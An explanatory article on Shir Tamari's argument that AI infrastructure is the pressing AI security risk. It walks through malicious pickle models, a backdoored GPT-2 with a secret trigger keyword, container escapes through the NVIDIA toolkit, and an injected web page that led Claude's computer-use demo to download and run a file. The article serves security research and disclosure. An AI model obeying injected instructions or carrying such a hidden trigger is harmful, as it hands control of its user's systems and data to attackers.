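# Shir Tamari's argument that infrastructure is the pressing AI security risk

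## What does Shir Tamari say about AI security?

Shir Tamari is a vulnerability researcher at Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. He and his colleagues look for ways to break into other companies' products and services, report their findings privately to the owners, and publish them once a fix exists. Since 2024, much of this work has dealt with AI infrastructure (the hardware, servers and software that train, store and run AI models) rather than how the models behave. Based on this work, he argues that the immediate security risk of AI lies in familiar kinds of flaws in this infrastructure, and that security teams should deal with those flaws first.

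### Career and earlier work

Tamari was once a consultant to several security companies, according to his biography for the podcast Screaming in the Cloud's *Find, Fix and Eliminate Cloud Vulnerabilities with Shir Tamari and Company*. His current title is uncertain. In April 2024, The Information, a technology news site, described him as Wiz's head of research. So did *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* in CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. But Kerem Gülen (2025) calls Tamari's colleague Nir Ohfeld head of vulnerability research, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*, a profile of Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, lists Luttwak as head of Wiz Research. All three could hold these titles at once, or Tamari may have changed jobs within Wiz.

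Konrad (2025) reported in *Exclusive Interview* that Google had announced a price of $32 billion for Wiz. In March 2026, the Bank of Israel announced in *Wiz transaction* (2026) that Wiz's shareholders would pay most of their tax on the sale in dollars.

Before AI, Tamari studied how the big cloud companies keep their customers' data separate. A cloud company puts many customers, called tenants, on the same machines, and in a cross-tenant attack one tenant reaches another's data. Wiz's author page *Shir Tamari* lists his posts on ExtraReplica, a set of flaws that opened one Microsoft Azure customer's database to another, and on NotLegit, a flaw in an Azure service that exposed hundreds of source code repositories. The same team's largest case was ChaosDB, which gave the researchers unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand Azure customers, according to Wiz's author page *Sagi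 Tzadik*. Tzadik later worked with Tamari on AI services too.

This history explains much of the argument. The team started from a type of flaw they already knew how to find, rather than from the question of what could go wrong with AI. When companies began renting out AI models the way others rent out databases, the team looked for that flaw in those services.

### The three parts of an AI application

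In April 2024 Wiz published a post about Hugging Face, an online library where developers share AI models and users can run them. The researchers split a typical AI application into the model, the application and the inference infrastructure, because an attacker would target each differently.

The model is the trained system, such as LLaMA or Whisper. Training produces the model weights, a large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An attacker can also craft inputs to make the model give false predictions.

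The application is the ordinary code that passes inputs to the model and uses its outputs. Even when the model works correctly, damage can happen if this code uses an output without checking it. In the researchers' example, the output contains an attacker's database command, and the database runs it when the application passes it on.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output from an input, and the inference infrastructure is whatever runs the model. This can be a user's own device or the machines of an AI-as-a-service provider, a company that hosts and runs models for many customers. An attacker can target this infrastructure by uploading a model file with a program hidden inside it. The file is usually in pickle, a Python format long used for model weights, which can run code when software loads the file, so the attack doesn't depend on what the model would output.

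The post does not name prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads so that it acts against its user's or operator's wishes. The software developer Simon Willison defines it as an attack on applications built on large language models, which puts it in the application part. In a 2024 case he describes, the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked a demonstration version of Anthropic's Claude that could operate a desktop computer. He used a web page that contained instructions to download a file and launch it. The fit is not perfect, since the model is what fails to distinguish instructions from other text. But the harm depends on what the application lets the model do, as it does in the database example in the Hugging Face post.

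Containers usually separate the tenants within the infrastructure. A container packages a program and separates it from others on the machine, but they all share the operating system's kernel, its innermost layer. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates tenants more strongly. Much of what Tamari and his colleagues recommend is based on this difference.

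### The statements, from April 2024 to July 2025

The team's Hugging Face post centers on the observation that "AI models in practice are actually code". They had uploaded a malicious model, run commands on the company's servers and reached a point where they could access other customers' models. They believed other providers would face the same problem because those providers also run customers' code, hold large amounts of data and are growing very fast. The post lists five team members at the end, including Tamari, while The Hacker News, in *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (2024), credited the post's statements to Tamari and Tzadik.

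The words most clearly Tamari's own come from a comment he gave CTech the same week. He said that the problems could affect any AI-as-a-service provider, and that providers who run users' models in a shared environment should check for them. He added that "isolation is the key" and that without it, an attacker could upload a malicious model, run code, and move on to the data of other customers or of the service itself. He also called for mature regulation and security practices. In that comment he was advising providers, and he did not rank infrastructure against other AI risks.

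Aaron Holmes, a reporter for The Information, opened his article on the Hugging Face work by writing that fear of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, should take second place to basic cybersecurity. Tamari and Luttwak described the break-in to him, but the comparison was Holmes's.

Wiz published *The risk in malicious AI models* in May 2024, about Replicate, another company that hosts models for customers. The Hacker News, in *Replicate AI Service* (2024), again credited Tamari and Tzadik. The researchers warned that companies were running models from strangers, even though such models "are code that could potentially be malicious". They were inconsistent about how widely their findings applied. They only "suspect" that the technique for running code is a pattern across the industry, but they also write that the Replicate case "proves our AI hypothesis to be true", the hypothesis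 being that providers in general struggle to keep tenants separate. Findings from two companies are decent evidence for that hypothesis, but they hardly prove it.

The claim that infrastructure is the pressing AI security risk appeared in a September 2024 post by Wiz about a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. This software from the chipmaker NVIDIA gives containers access to GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, and the flaw let a malicious container take over the machine it ran on. The post concludes that AI infrastructure and the tools around it are the source of "the real and immediate security risk for AI applications today". The next sentence contrasts "old-school" infrastructure vulnerabilities with the hype about "futuristic AI-based attacks". The Hacker News, in *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2024), attributed that sentence to Tamari, Ronen Shustin and Andres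 Riancho. A reference list in the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* credits the post to the same three people and dates it 26 September.

A technical follow-up came in 2025, after NVIDIA found that its original patch did not fully solve the problem. Wiz again listed Tamari on the team. The researchers did not repeat the remark about hype. They said that containers are not a strong security barrier, and that designers should "assume a vulnerability" and put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, behind them.

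In July 2025, the team disclosed another flaw in the same NVIDIA toolkit in a Wiz post titled *NVIDIAScape*. The post's conclusion is nearly the same as the one from ten months earlier.

| | September 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | "real and immediate security risk" | "most real and immediate risk" |
| Its source | "AI infrastructure and tooling" | "underlying infrastructure and tooling" |
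| The object of the hype | "futuristic AI-based attacks" | "futuristic, AI-based attacks" |
| The place of "old-school" flaws | "the immediate risk" | "the immediate threat" |

The 2025 wording adds the word "most", which is the one change that might matter. The 2024 wording implies that infrastructure is the only source of real risk, while the later wording leaves room for other risks that are real but less pressing. Nothing else in the post suggests that the team meant to soften the claim, and the difference may be an accident of editing.

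Tamari's part in the 2025 text is less certain than in the earlier ones. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) credits him and Ohfeld with finding the flaw. The Hacker News quoted both on how the attack works, but attributed the sentence about futuristic attacks to Wiz as a company, and the list of team members at the end of the post omits Tamari. The famous sentences are therefore joint or corporate statements about work in which he had a leading part. It is fair to treat the argument as his, though he never made the strongest version of it alone.

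### The argument in premises

Nowhere did Tamari set the reasoning out formally, but the posts together support this reconstruction:

1. AI models are code. To run a stranger's model is to run a stranger's program.
2. AI-as-a-service providers run strangers' models on machines that many customers share.
3. The barriers between those customers are weak.
4. Conclusion: security teams should deal with infrastructure first.

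The claim that models are code rests mostly on the Hugging Face and Replicate posts. The evidence on sharing comes from the first NVIDIA post. After looking into Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core (the AI platform of the German software company SAP) and others, the researchers reported there that providers tend to run models in containers, with several customers' applications on the same GPU. The NVIDIA flaws are the main evidence for the claim that the barriers are weak, although at Replicate the researchers got past them through a message queue that customers shared.

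If all three premises hold, they show that infrastructure is a serious risk, but not that it is the most pressing one. That would also require the other risks competing for a security team's time to be smaller or further off, and the posts support this with only one sentence about hype and no evidence.

Tamari's premises also concern providers, while his conclusion is meant for security teams in general. The first NVIDIA post narrows that gap somewhat, because Wiz gave the example of a single user who downloads a malicious container from an untrusted source and loses control of a workstation, with no other tenant involved. The researchers also said that how urgently an organization should patch depends on how it has arranged its systems and how far it trusts what it runs. An organization that lets outsiders supply containers or models is at higher risk, while one that runs only its own software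 on its own machines is presumably at lower risk, though the post gives no figure for the difference.

Putting infrastructure first means fairly ordinary work. The researchers want security teams to ask their company's AI engineers which tools and models they use. They also want organizations to have a controlled process for running models, so that they know where each model came from and that nobody has tampered with it, and to separate tenants with a virtual machine or an equally strong barrier.

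### Infrastructure or prompts?

In the posts and press comments from April 2024 to July 2025, neither Tamari nor his co-authors ever rank infrastructure above prompt injection, though people could easily sum up their argument as "worry about infrastructure, not prompts". The Hugging Face post lists attacks through a model's inputs as two of the three ways to attack an AI application, and doesn't suggest that they matter less.

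When the researchers do write about prompts, they usually mean confidential data that an attacker might steal through the servers. The flaw at Replicate would have exposed every customer's prompts and results, including any personal information in them, and let an attacker change the results. The team began its NVIDIA research by asking whether a shared GPU could leak other customers' models, prompts or datasets.

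The posts contrast infrastructure with "futuristic AI-based attacks", which the researchers never define. The phrase most naturally means attacks that AI systems carry out. The Stack, a technology news site, read it that way in 2024 and said the contrast was with "more nebulous fears" about AI's hacking abilities. It would also be odd to call prompt injection futuristic, since the term dated from 2022 and researchers were demonstrating the attack on real products.

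On that reading, part of the contrast is out of date, because AI-based attacks are no longer "futuristic". In CTech's *Wiz's AI hacker hunter*, a 2026 profile of the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, Nagli says that he used to hope to wake up to a new vulnerability and that "Today AI tells me it hacked the organization". That is an AI-based attack, though a friendly one, and it happens at Tamari's own company. This doesn't mean infrastructure matters less, because an AI that hacks organizations may well get in through the same old-school flaws.

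The distinction between infrastructure and prompts has also become less clear at Wiz. For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the company's threat researchers set up decoy AI servers and recorded what attackers did to them. One of the three patterns they describe is blind prompt injection, which they classify as an attack on infrastructure.

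## Why does he treat an AI model as code?

When Tamari and his colleagues call AI models code, they mean the files and packages from which a computer can rebuild a working model. Training produces a set of numbers, but people rarely share the numbers alone. The packages they share often contain instructions that the computer carries out while rebuilding the model. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, also treat models as code. Their security policy, *SECURITY.md*, includes the line "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

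### What happens when a model loads

A Python program holds a model in memory as many linked objects. Python's pickle module saves them as instructions for rebuilding each object, and when someone opens the file, Python carries out those instructions in order. Most are harmless, such as making a list or putting a number in it, but Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, point to two more powerful kinds. One fetches a function by name from the software on the machine, and the other calls that function with inputs from the file. Legitimate models need both, because rebuilding a complicated object means calling the function that makes it. An attacker can use the same two kinds of instruction to fetch and call the function that runs operating system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, even if the victim never uses the model.

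Models can also come with ordinary Python files. If a model has a new design that the standard libraries can't build, its author puts the missing code next to the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain that turning on a "trust remote code" setting lets those files run with the same rights as the user's other programs. They found many people in developers' discussions who thought the setting only let descriptive data load.

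Finally, some providers accept models as complete containers. Replicate's format, Cog, packs the model with the libraries it needs and a small web server. Whoever uploads the container chooses all the software in it, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a file format.

### A doctored GPT-2 at Hugging Face

Any user could upload a model to Hugging Face and try it through the Inference API, which ran the model on the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and flagged those it considered dangerous. According to Wiz, Hugging Face ran them anyway because the community still used the format.

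The researchers copied GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and changed it so that loading it opened a connection through which they could send commands. They uploaded the copy as a private model, sent it a request, and gained control of the container it ran in. For convenience, they then made a second version that answered normal questions normally but treated a secret keyword as a command for the server, so someone testing it by chatting with it would have noticed nothing.

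So far the researchers controlled only their own container, and the service was more or less meant to let users run their own models in their own containers. Hugging Face used Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of servers called a cluster, on Amazon's cloud. A server in Amazon's cloud can request its identity and credentials from an internal service, and a permissive default let containers on the server request them too. The researchers obtained the server's identity and exchanged it for access to the cluster. They needed the cluster's name to do this, and they failed to guess it, but another default permission let them look it up. They could then list the cluster's containers and read secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. Apart from the doctored model, none of these steps involved AI.

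It is less clear how far the researchers got. In the post's introduction, they write that they used "container escape techniques" and compromised the entire service. The technical account describes no escape through a flaw in the container software. The researchers used a borrowed identity and obtained some secrets, and they considered this proof that they could move further. In a short incident record, Wiz makes the stronger claim that the team reached other customers' models and datasets. The published steps support the more cautious claim that moving further was possible.

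Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from obtaining the server's identity. Hugging Face replied in a post that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack and had begun using Wiz's products. Neither company was therefore neutral.

The team found a separate problem in Spaces, where users host small AI applications. A user supplies instructions, and Hugging Face follows them to build an image, the stored copy from which a container starts. The running application was well isolated, so the researchers moved their commands to the build stage, which ran somewhere else. From there they could reach the internal registry where Hugging Face kept finished images, including those of other customers. The registry's access restrictions were so loose that the researchers could have overwritten any image in it.

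That would have allowed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a component they already trust. An application's owner could have reviewed all its code and still run the attacker's version, because the swap would happen after the review. Wiz describes this attack as a possibility and doesn't report overwriting anyone's image. The finding is also weak evidence that models are code, because the researchers uploaded a build recipe, which is already accepted to be code.

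### Replicate's request queue

At Replicate, the researchers uploaded a malicious container in the Cog format and gained full privileges inside it. This helped them less than it had at Hugging Face. Wiz explains that the container had no special privileges on the underlying server and no account for sending commands to the cluster.

It did have a neighboring container. Kubernetes can group containers that work together, and the containers in a group share a network even if they can't see each other's programs. The researchers noticed an open connection from the neighboring container to a server running Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The traffic was unencrypted, and by reading it they worked out that the server held a queue of requests waiting for models to answer them. They didn't have the password, but the neighboring container had already logged in, so they inserted their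 own commands into its connection and the server accepted them.

The queue served many customers, so the team planned its test around a second account of its own to avoid touching anyone else's data. The researchers took a request out of the queue, changed the address that Replicate notifies about progress, and put the request back. Their server then received the prompt and the model's output, and they showed they could also alter the output. An attacker could therefore read and change requests in the queue. This would very likely have worked against every Replicate customer, though this is an inference.

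Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and wrote that no customer data was compromised. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on Replicate's blog, nickstenning wrote that the company had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Within 24 hours, Replicate had encrypted its internal traffic and removed some network privileges from model containers.

### SAP and the Black Hat talk

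Wiz's *SAPwned* covers the third case, SAP AI Core, which let customers run their own code by design. The researchers got around the network restrictions on their container, found internal services that required no password, and gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. SAP finished its fixes in May 2024, after the team bypassed the first patch. Wiz again reported that no customer data was compromised.

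Tzadik and his teammate Hillai Ben-Sasson presented all three cases at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. In an interview for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Ben-Sasson said, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", meaning models, datasets and code. This seems at odds with the assurances about customer data. Perhaps Wiz counts data as compromised only if someone hostile gets it, or perhaps Ben-Sasson meant that the artifacts were within reach, which is mostly how they are described in the written posts.

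In the same article, Luttwak said that "AI security is also infrastructure security". The word "also" makes his claim milder than the one in Wiz's September 2024 post on the NVIDIA flaw, where Wiz called infrastructure the source of the real and immediate risk. The three break-ins support Luttwak's claim better.

### Unit 42's findings at Google and Microsoft

All of this evidence comes from one team at Wiz, which sells cloud security. The best outside support comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells cloud security.

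A model's name on Hugging Face combines its author's name with its own title, and when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name again. Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two platforms for running models, still offered models whose authors no longer had accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned author name, uploaded a model with a backdoor under the old title, and gained access to the environment where the platform deployed it. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited reach, so an attack would probably have harmed the customer who picked the model from Google's catalog rather than other tenants.

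Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. Thousands of open-source projects also refer to models by names that a stranger could claim. Developers can protect themselves by specifying an exact version of a model or keeping their own copy.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reports the other finding, which didn't depend on an abandoned model. When a developer uploaded a model to Vertex AI, Google's software first put the file in a storage area called a bucket. Unless the developer chose a bucket, the software generated a name from the customer's project and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who guessed the name could create the bucket first. The software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it put the model in the attacker's bucket.

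Google's service collected the file about 2.5 seconds later. In Unit 42's test, an automatic function replaced it in about 1.4 seconds with a malicious pickle file, which stole credentials when the service loaded it. With those credentials, the researchers could read model files from other deployments in their test environment. The attack worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet. Unit 42 reported it on 5 March 2026. Google added random characters to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. The researchers had used a language model to search the code for such flaws, and they write that analysis that once took days is now much faster.

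Tamari told CTech in 2024 that these problems could affect any AI-as-a-service provider, and researchers have now run malicious models or code at Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP, Google and Microsoft. These cases make his warning look sensible, but they can't show how common the problem is, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

### Model files that contain no code

The premise that an AI model is code is false for safetensors files, which are very common. A safetensors file contains a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and no instructions to carry out. Hugging Face created the format to replace pickle. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it, and the firm's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) describes a weakness that let someone append extra data, so that two programs might read the same file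 as two different models. That flaw is much less serious than running programs by design, as pickle does.

"AI models in practice are actually code" is therefore a claim about how models are packaged, and the qualifier "in practice" is important. Wiz doesn't seem to disagree. After the Replicate case, Luttwak told Elizabeth Montalbano of the news site Dark Reading that companies should move to safetensors or similar formats, which he said would reduce the attack surface "dramatically".

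Much of that move has happened. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and its developers are working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch itself. But Qin and colleagues still found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had all published some. The figure probably overstates how often people load pickle, since developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, as *PickleBall* (2025) notes.

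In 2024, Hugging Face decided against banning pickle and chose what it called a middle ground of warnings, scanning and stronger separation. It scans every upload with several tools, while Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning at the four other model-sharing platforms they studied.

Scanning helps, but not enough to make a stranger's pickle file safe. Hugging Face's main tool, PickleScan, relies partly on a list of dangerous functions, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past it. PickleScan also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in a test by Qin and colleagues, and with that many false alarms, people may well learn to ignore the warnings. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark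 and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones.

Even a file without code needs software to load it, and that software can have flaws. Unit 42 found such flaws in three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and a team at Apple and a Swiss university. Each library read a description of the model's design that came with the weights, and called whatever function the description named. An attacker could put the name of a dangerous function there without changing the weights. Two of the three libraries worked only with safetensors files. Unit 42 told the developers in April 2025, and all three fixed their code. By December, Unit 42 had found no real attacks that used the flaws.

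*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six more flaws in loading tools that their makers promote as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine learning library. It concludes that safe loading "cannot be guaranteed by the file format". PyTorch's restricted loader, which should accept little besides weights, has also had flaws. *CVE-2025-32434* (CVE Program, 2025) records one that let attackers run commands through the loader, and *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes another that could corrupt memory.

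Even with these findings, safetensors is still safer than pickle. Pickle runs code by design, so no patch can remove that ability without breaking some legitimate models. An attacker using a safetensors file needs a bug in some other program, which that program's developers can fix.

Custom code is harder to get rid of, because new model designs need it. Siddiq and colleagues found it in only 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories (36,697 of about 2.1 million), but these include DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms they studied fully isolated custom code while a model loaded.

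A better file format helps even less when a provider accepts whole containers or lets customers run training code. The researchers didn't need a pickle file at Replicate or SAP. These providers agree to run their customers' programs, so each customer's safety depends on how well the provider keeps those programs apart.

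## Why are customers who share GPU servers at risk from one another?

Customers who share a GPU server are at risk because usually only containers separate them. The software that connects containers to GPUs has had several flaws that let a hostile container take over the whole server. Providers put customers on the same server largely to save money. GPUs are expensive, as Luttwak said in CyberWire's *Exposing AI's Achilles heel* (2024), and a customer who sends only occasional requests would leave a dedicated GPU idle most of the time.

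The Wiz researchers put aside their search for leaks in the GPU itself when they saw how much could go wrong in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Luttwak told CyberWire they wanted a target that would affect the whole AI industry, and almost everyone who runs AI in containers on GPUs uses the toolkit.

### Why the toolkit has so much power

A container normally has no access to the hardware of the server it runs on (the host). To use a GPU, it needs access to the device and to NVIDIA's driver files. The toolkit provides this access when the container starts. Wiz calls the toolkit the industry standard, and many AI platforms come with it preinstalled.

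The container can't attach the host's devices and files itself, because a container with that ability would hardly be a barrier. The toolkit therefore attaches them from the host, with the host's privileges. Wiz explains that the container's files are already in place at that point, but some of the restrictions on the running container don't apply yet. So a program with full power over the host is handling files that a stranger may have prepared. If those files make the program do something it shouldn't, the damage happens on the host.

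### The 2024 flaw and its incomplete patch

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, comes from a backward-compatibility feature that lets a container bring its own copies of some NVIDIA libraries. The toolkit looks for them in a certain folder inside the container and mounts them, which makes them also appear where programs expect to find libraries. It checks that every path stays inside the container before mounting anything, then mounts the items one by one without checking again.

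Each mount can change what the remaining paths point to. In the attack that Wiz describes, the first item is a folder with a library's name. Mounting it replaces the contents of the folder that the toolkit is working through. The second item was an ordinary file when the toolkit checked it, but after the first mount, a link to the top of the host's file system is in its place. The toolkit follows the link and makes all the host's files visible inside the container.

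At this point the attacker can read the host's files but not change them. However, some of those files are sockets, which are channels to running programs, and Linux lets a program send messages through a socket even when the files around it are read-only. One socket belongs to Docker, the program that starts containers on the host. The researchers used this socket to request a new container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

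CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10, though INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 8.3. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. That figure covers environments with the vulnerable software, including those of companies that run only their own containers and so face no threat from other customers.

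NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September 2024, less than four weeks after Wiz reported the flaw, but the patch left a way to bypass the check. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing the bypass. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* says the company's own researchers found it while reviewing the patch, and both accounts may be true. The bypass became CVE-2025-23359, with a severity score of 8.3 according to The Hacker News (2025).

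With its second fix, NVIDIA went further and switched off the risky feature for most users. According to NVIDIA's record in the vulnerability catalog GCVE, the toolkit no longer mounts a container's libraries in the usual place by default. Trend Micro warned that anyone who switched the feature back on would still be vulnerable.

### The tests at Replicate and DigitalOcean

Because so many providers used the toolkit, the team could try the same attack on several of them. Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented two of these tests at the Black Hat conference in 2025.

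At Replicate, the researchers had already reached the database of customers' requests once, without knowing its password. This time they escaped from their container, searched the host, and found the password. It let them reach the prompts and outputs of both public and private models, and interfere with them. Replicate had encrypted its internal traffic after the first break-in, but encryption doesn't stop someone who can read the password on the host.

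The researchers ran the other test at Paperspace, a GPU service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The host held powerful credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, and the researchers used them to list more than 700 servers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho say they could have accessed models, source code and customers' secrets. The example on their slides seems to be a secret belonging to Riancho's own test container, which would fit Luttwak's remark to CyberWire that the team tries not to touch real customers' data.

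In the DigitalOcean case, the credentials on one host worked across the cluster, so even a customer with a GPU or a whole server to itself could have been exposed.

### NVIDIAScape

The flaw that Wiz named NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266) is simpler. While a container is starting, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper takes some settings from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Wiz explains that the helper inherited these variables from the container's image, so whoever built the image chose them.

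A standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library. An attacker could set that variable and put a malicious library in the image, which the helper would then load, running the attacker's code on the host. This attack needs no swapped files or socket, and the malicious image takes only three lines of instructions to build.

Wiz's researchers demonstrated the attack in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working attacks on widely used products. They won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its bulletin and a fix in July. This time Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable, based on an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*.

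Wiz's post makes a small error by listing version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for installing the toolkit across a cluster, as affected. NVIDIA's record, in GCVE (2025), lists only versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and SC Media reports from NVIDIA's bulletin that 25.3.1 contains the fix.

The toolkit has since had another serious flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates to 1 July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes it as another case of checking something and using it later.

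| Flaw | What went wrong | Severity | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A path changed between check and use | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The first patch left a way around it | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged helper took settings from the container | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between check and use | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

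The first three flaws all involve the toolkit's support for libraries that a container supplies. NVIDIA's engineers knew by the end of 2024 that this feature was dangerous, yet it led to another critical flaw in 2025.

### One hostile customer among three

Suppose a provider runs containers for three customers on one host. Customer A is hostile, customer B runs a model it trained at its own expense, and customer C runs a chatbot whose users type in personal information. The table shows what A can get.

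| | Before an escape | After an escape | After an escape, if each customer has a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A's own | B's and C's too | A's own |
| Prompts and outputs | A's own | B's and C's too, and A can change them | A's own |
| Stored data | A's own | Whatever B and C keep on the host | A's own |
| Credentials | A's own | B's, C's and the host's | A's own, plus any that the provider left in A's virtual machine |

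With the 2024 flaw, A could first read files on the host, which may include B's weights and various passwords. The prompts of C's users might never be saved to a file, so A would need control of the host to get them. Wiz notes that an attacker with that control can monitor network traffic and inspect running programs.

The last column differs because the toolkit would run inside A's virtual machine. A could still exploit the flaw, but would take over only that virtual machine, which holds nothing of B's or C's. To go further, A would need a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines. Luttwak told CyberWire that such flaws are "very, very rare" compared with container escapes and flaws in the Linux kernel, but he gave no figures.

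Virtual machines don't fully protect customers from one another, mainly because of credentials. If the provider leaves a password for the whole cluster inside A's virtual machine, A can use it to log in to other systems over the network, much as the team did at Hugging Face with a borrowed identity.

### Other ways to steal a model

For customer B, the weights may be the most valuable thing on the host. RAND (2024), a policy research organization, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone who steals a model pays none of that and needs only enough computing power to run it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and pass it on.

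RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Container escapes fit best in the category for running unauthorized code, and the 2024 NVIDIA flaw has belonged to three of that category's four types at different times. NVIDIA didn't know about the flaw at first, then only partly patched it, and now has a full patch that some servers may still lack.

The other categories include stealing passwords, bribing or extorting employees, breaking into buildings, and tampering with a supplier's products. A thief can also question a model many times and use its answers to build an imitation. Virtual machines protect against very little of this. RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't protect against the others. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

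RAND was writing about companies with the most advanced models, which probably have less to fear from another customer on the same server. At the third of its five security levels, RAND calls for dedicated devices for model weights. At the fourth, it adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and can protect it even from someone who controls the host. Attacks through shared servers are more likely to matter to smaller companies that rent space for their models. Their models are also easier to steal, because the leading models take up terabytes and copying that much data is easier to notice.

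RAND has since applied the same approach to the know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of it can be explained in a short conversation, so technical barriers of any kind do less to protect it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

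### What Wiz recommends

The toolkit's record supports Wiz's advice to "assume a vulnerability" and put a stronger barrier, such as virtualization, behind every container. The toolkit had four serious flaws in less than two years, and each time a provider without a second barrier could only patch and hope that no attacker had already broken in.

Wiz refers designers to PEACH, its framework for reviewing how well a service separates its tenants. The letters stand for privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. The team's own break-ins illustrate all five:

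- **Privilege:** Hugging Face's containers could borrow the server's identity.
- **Encryption:** Replicate's internal traffic was readable.
- **Authentication:** Some of SAP's internal services asked for no password.
- **Connectivity:** Replicate's model containers shared a network with a more trusted neighbor.
- **Hygiene:** DigitalOcean's host had powerful credentials lying around.

Giving every customer a virtual machine can mean redesigning a service, so some providers will want a lighter option. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend "safe container technologies" such as gVisor, a Google tool that puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel. Luttwak told CyberWire that gVisor reduces the risk significantly without changing the whole architecture, but is less secure than a full virtual machine.

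The 2024 flaw also affected gVisor. Wiz confirmed that an attacker could mount the host's files inside a gVisor container, although taking control of the host required some changes to the attack on certain versions of Linux. gVisor probably didn't prevent this because it restricts what a container does, and the mistake was in the toolkit. gVisor is still safer than an ordinary container, but this case suggests that it shouldn't be the one strong barrier Wiz asks for.

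Luttwak told CyberWire that a company should either check where a model came from or run it in a separate virtual machine. Wiz adds that a host can need the patch urgently even if nobody can reach it from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the container image.

### Has anyone used these flaws?

To use the NVIDIA flaws that Wiz described, an attacker must get a malicious container image to run on the target. If a provider lets customers run their own containers, the attacker can open an account and run the image. Elsewhere, the attacker would have to fool an employee or tamper with a source of images that the company trusts.

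In November 2024, Luttwak told CyberWire that Wiz had not seen anyone exploit the first flaw. He added that Wiz sees only cloud environments and that NVIDIA wouldn't see an attack either, because it would happen on someone else's machine.

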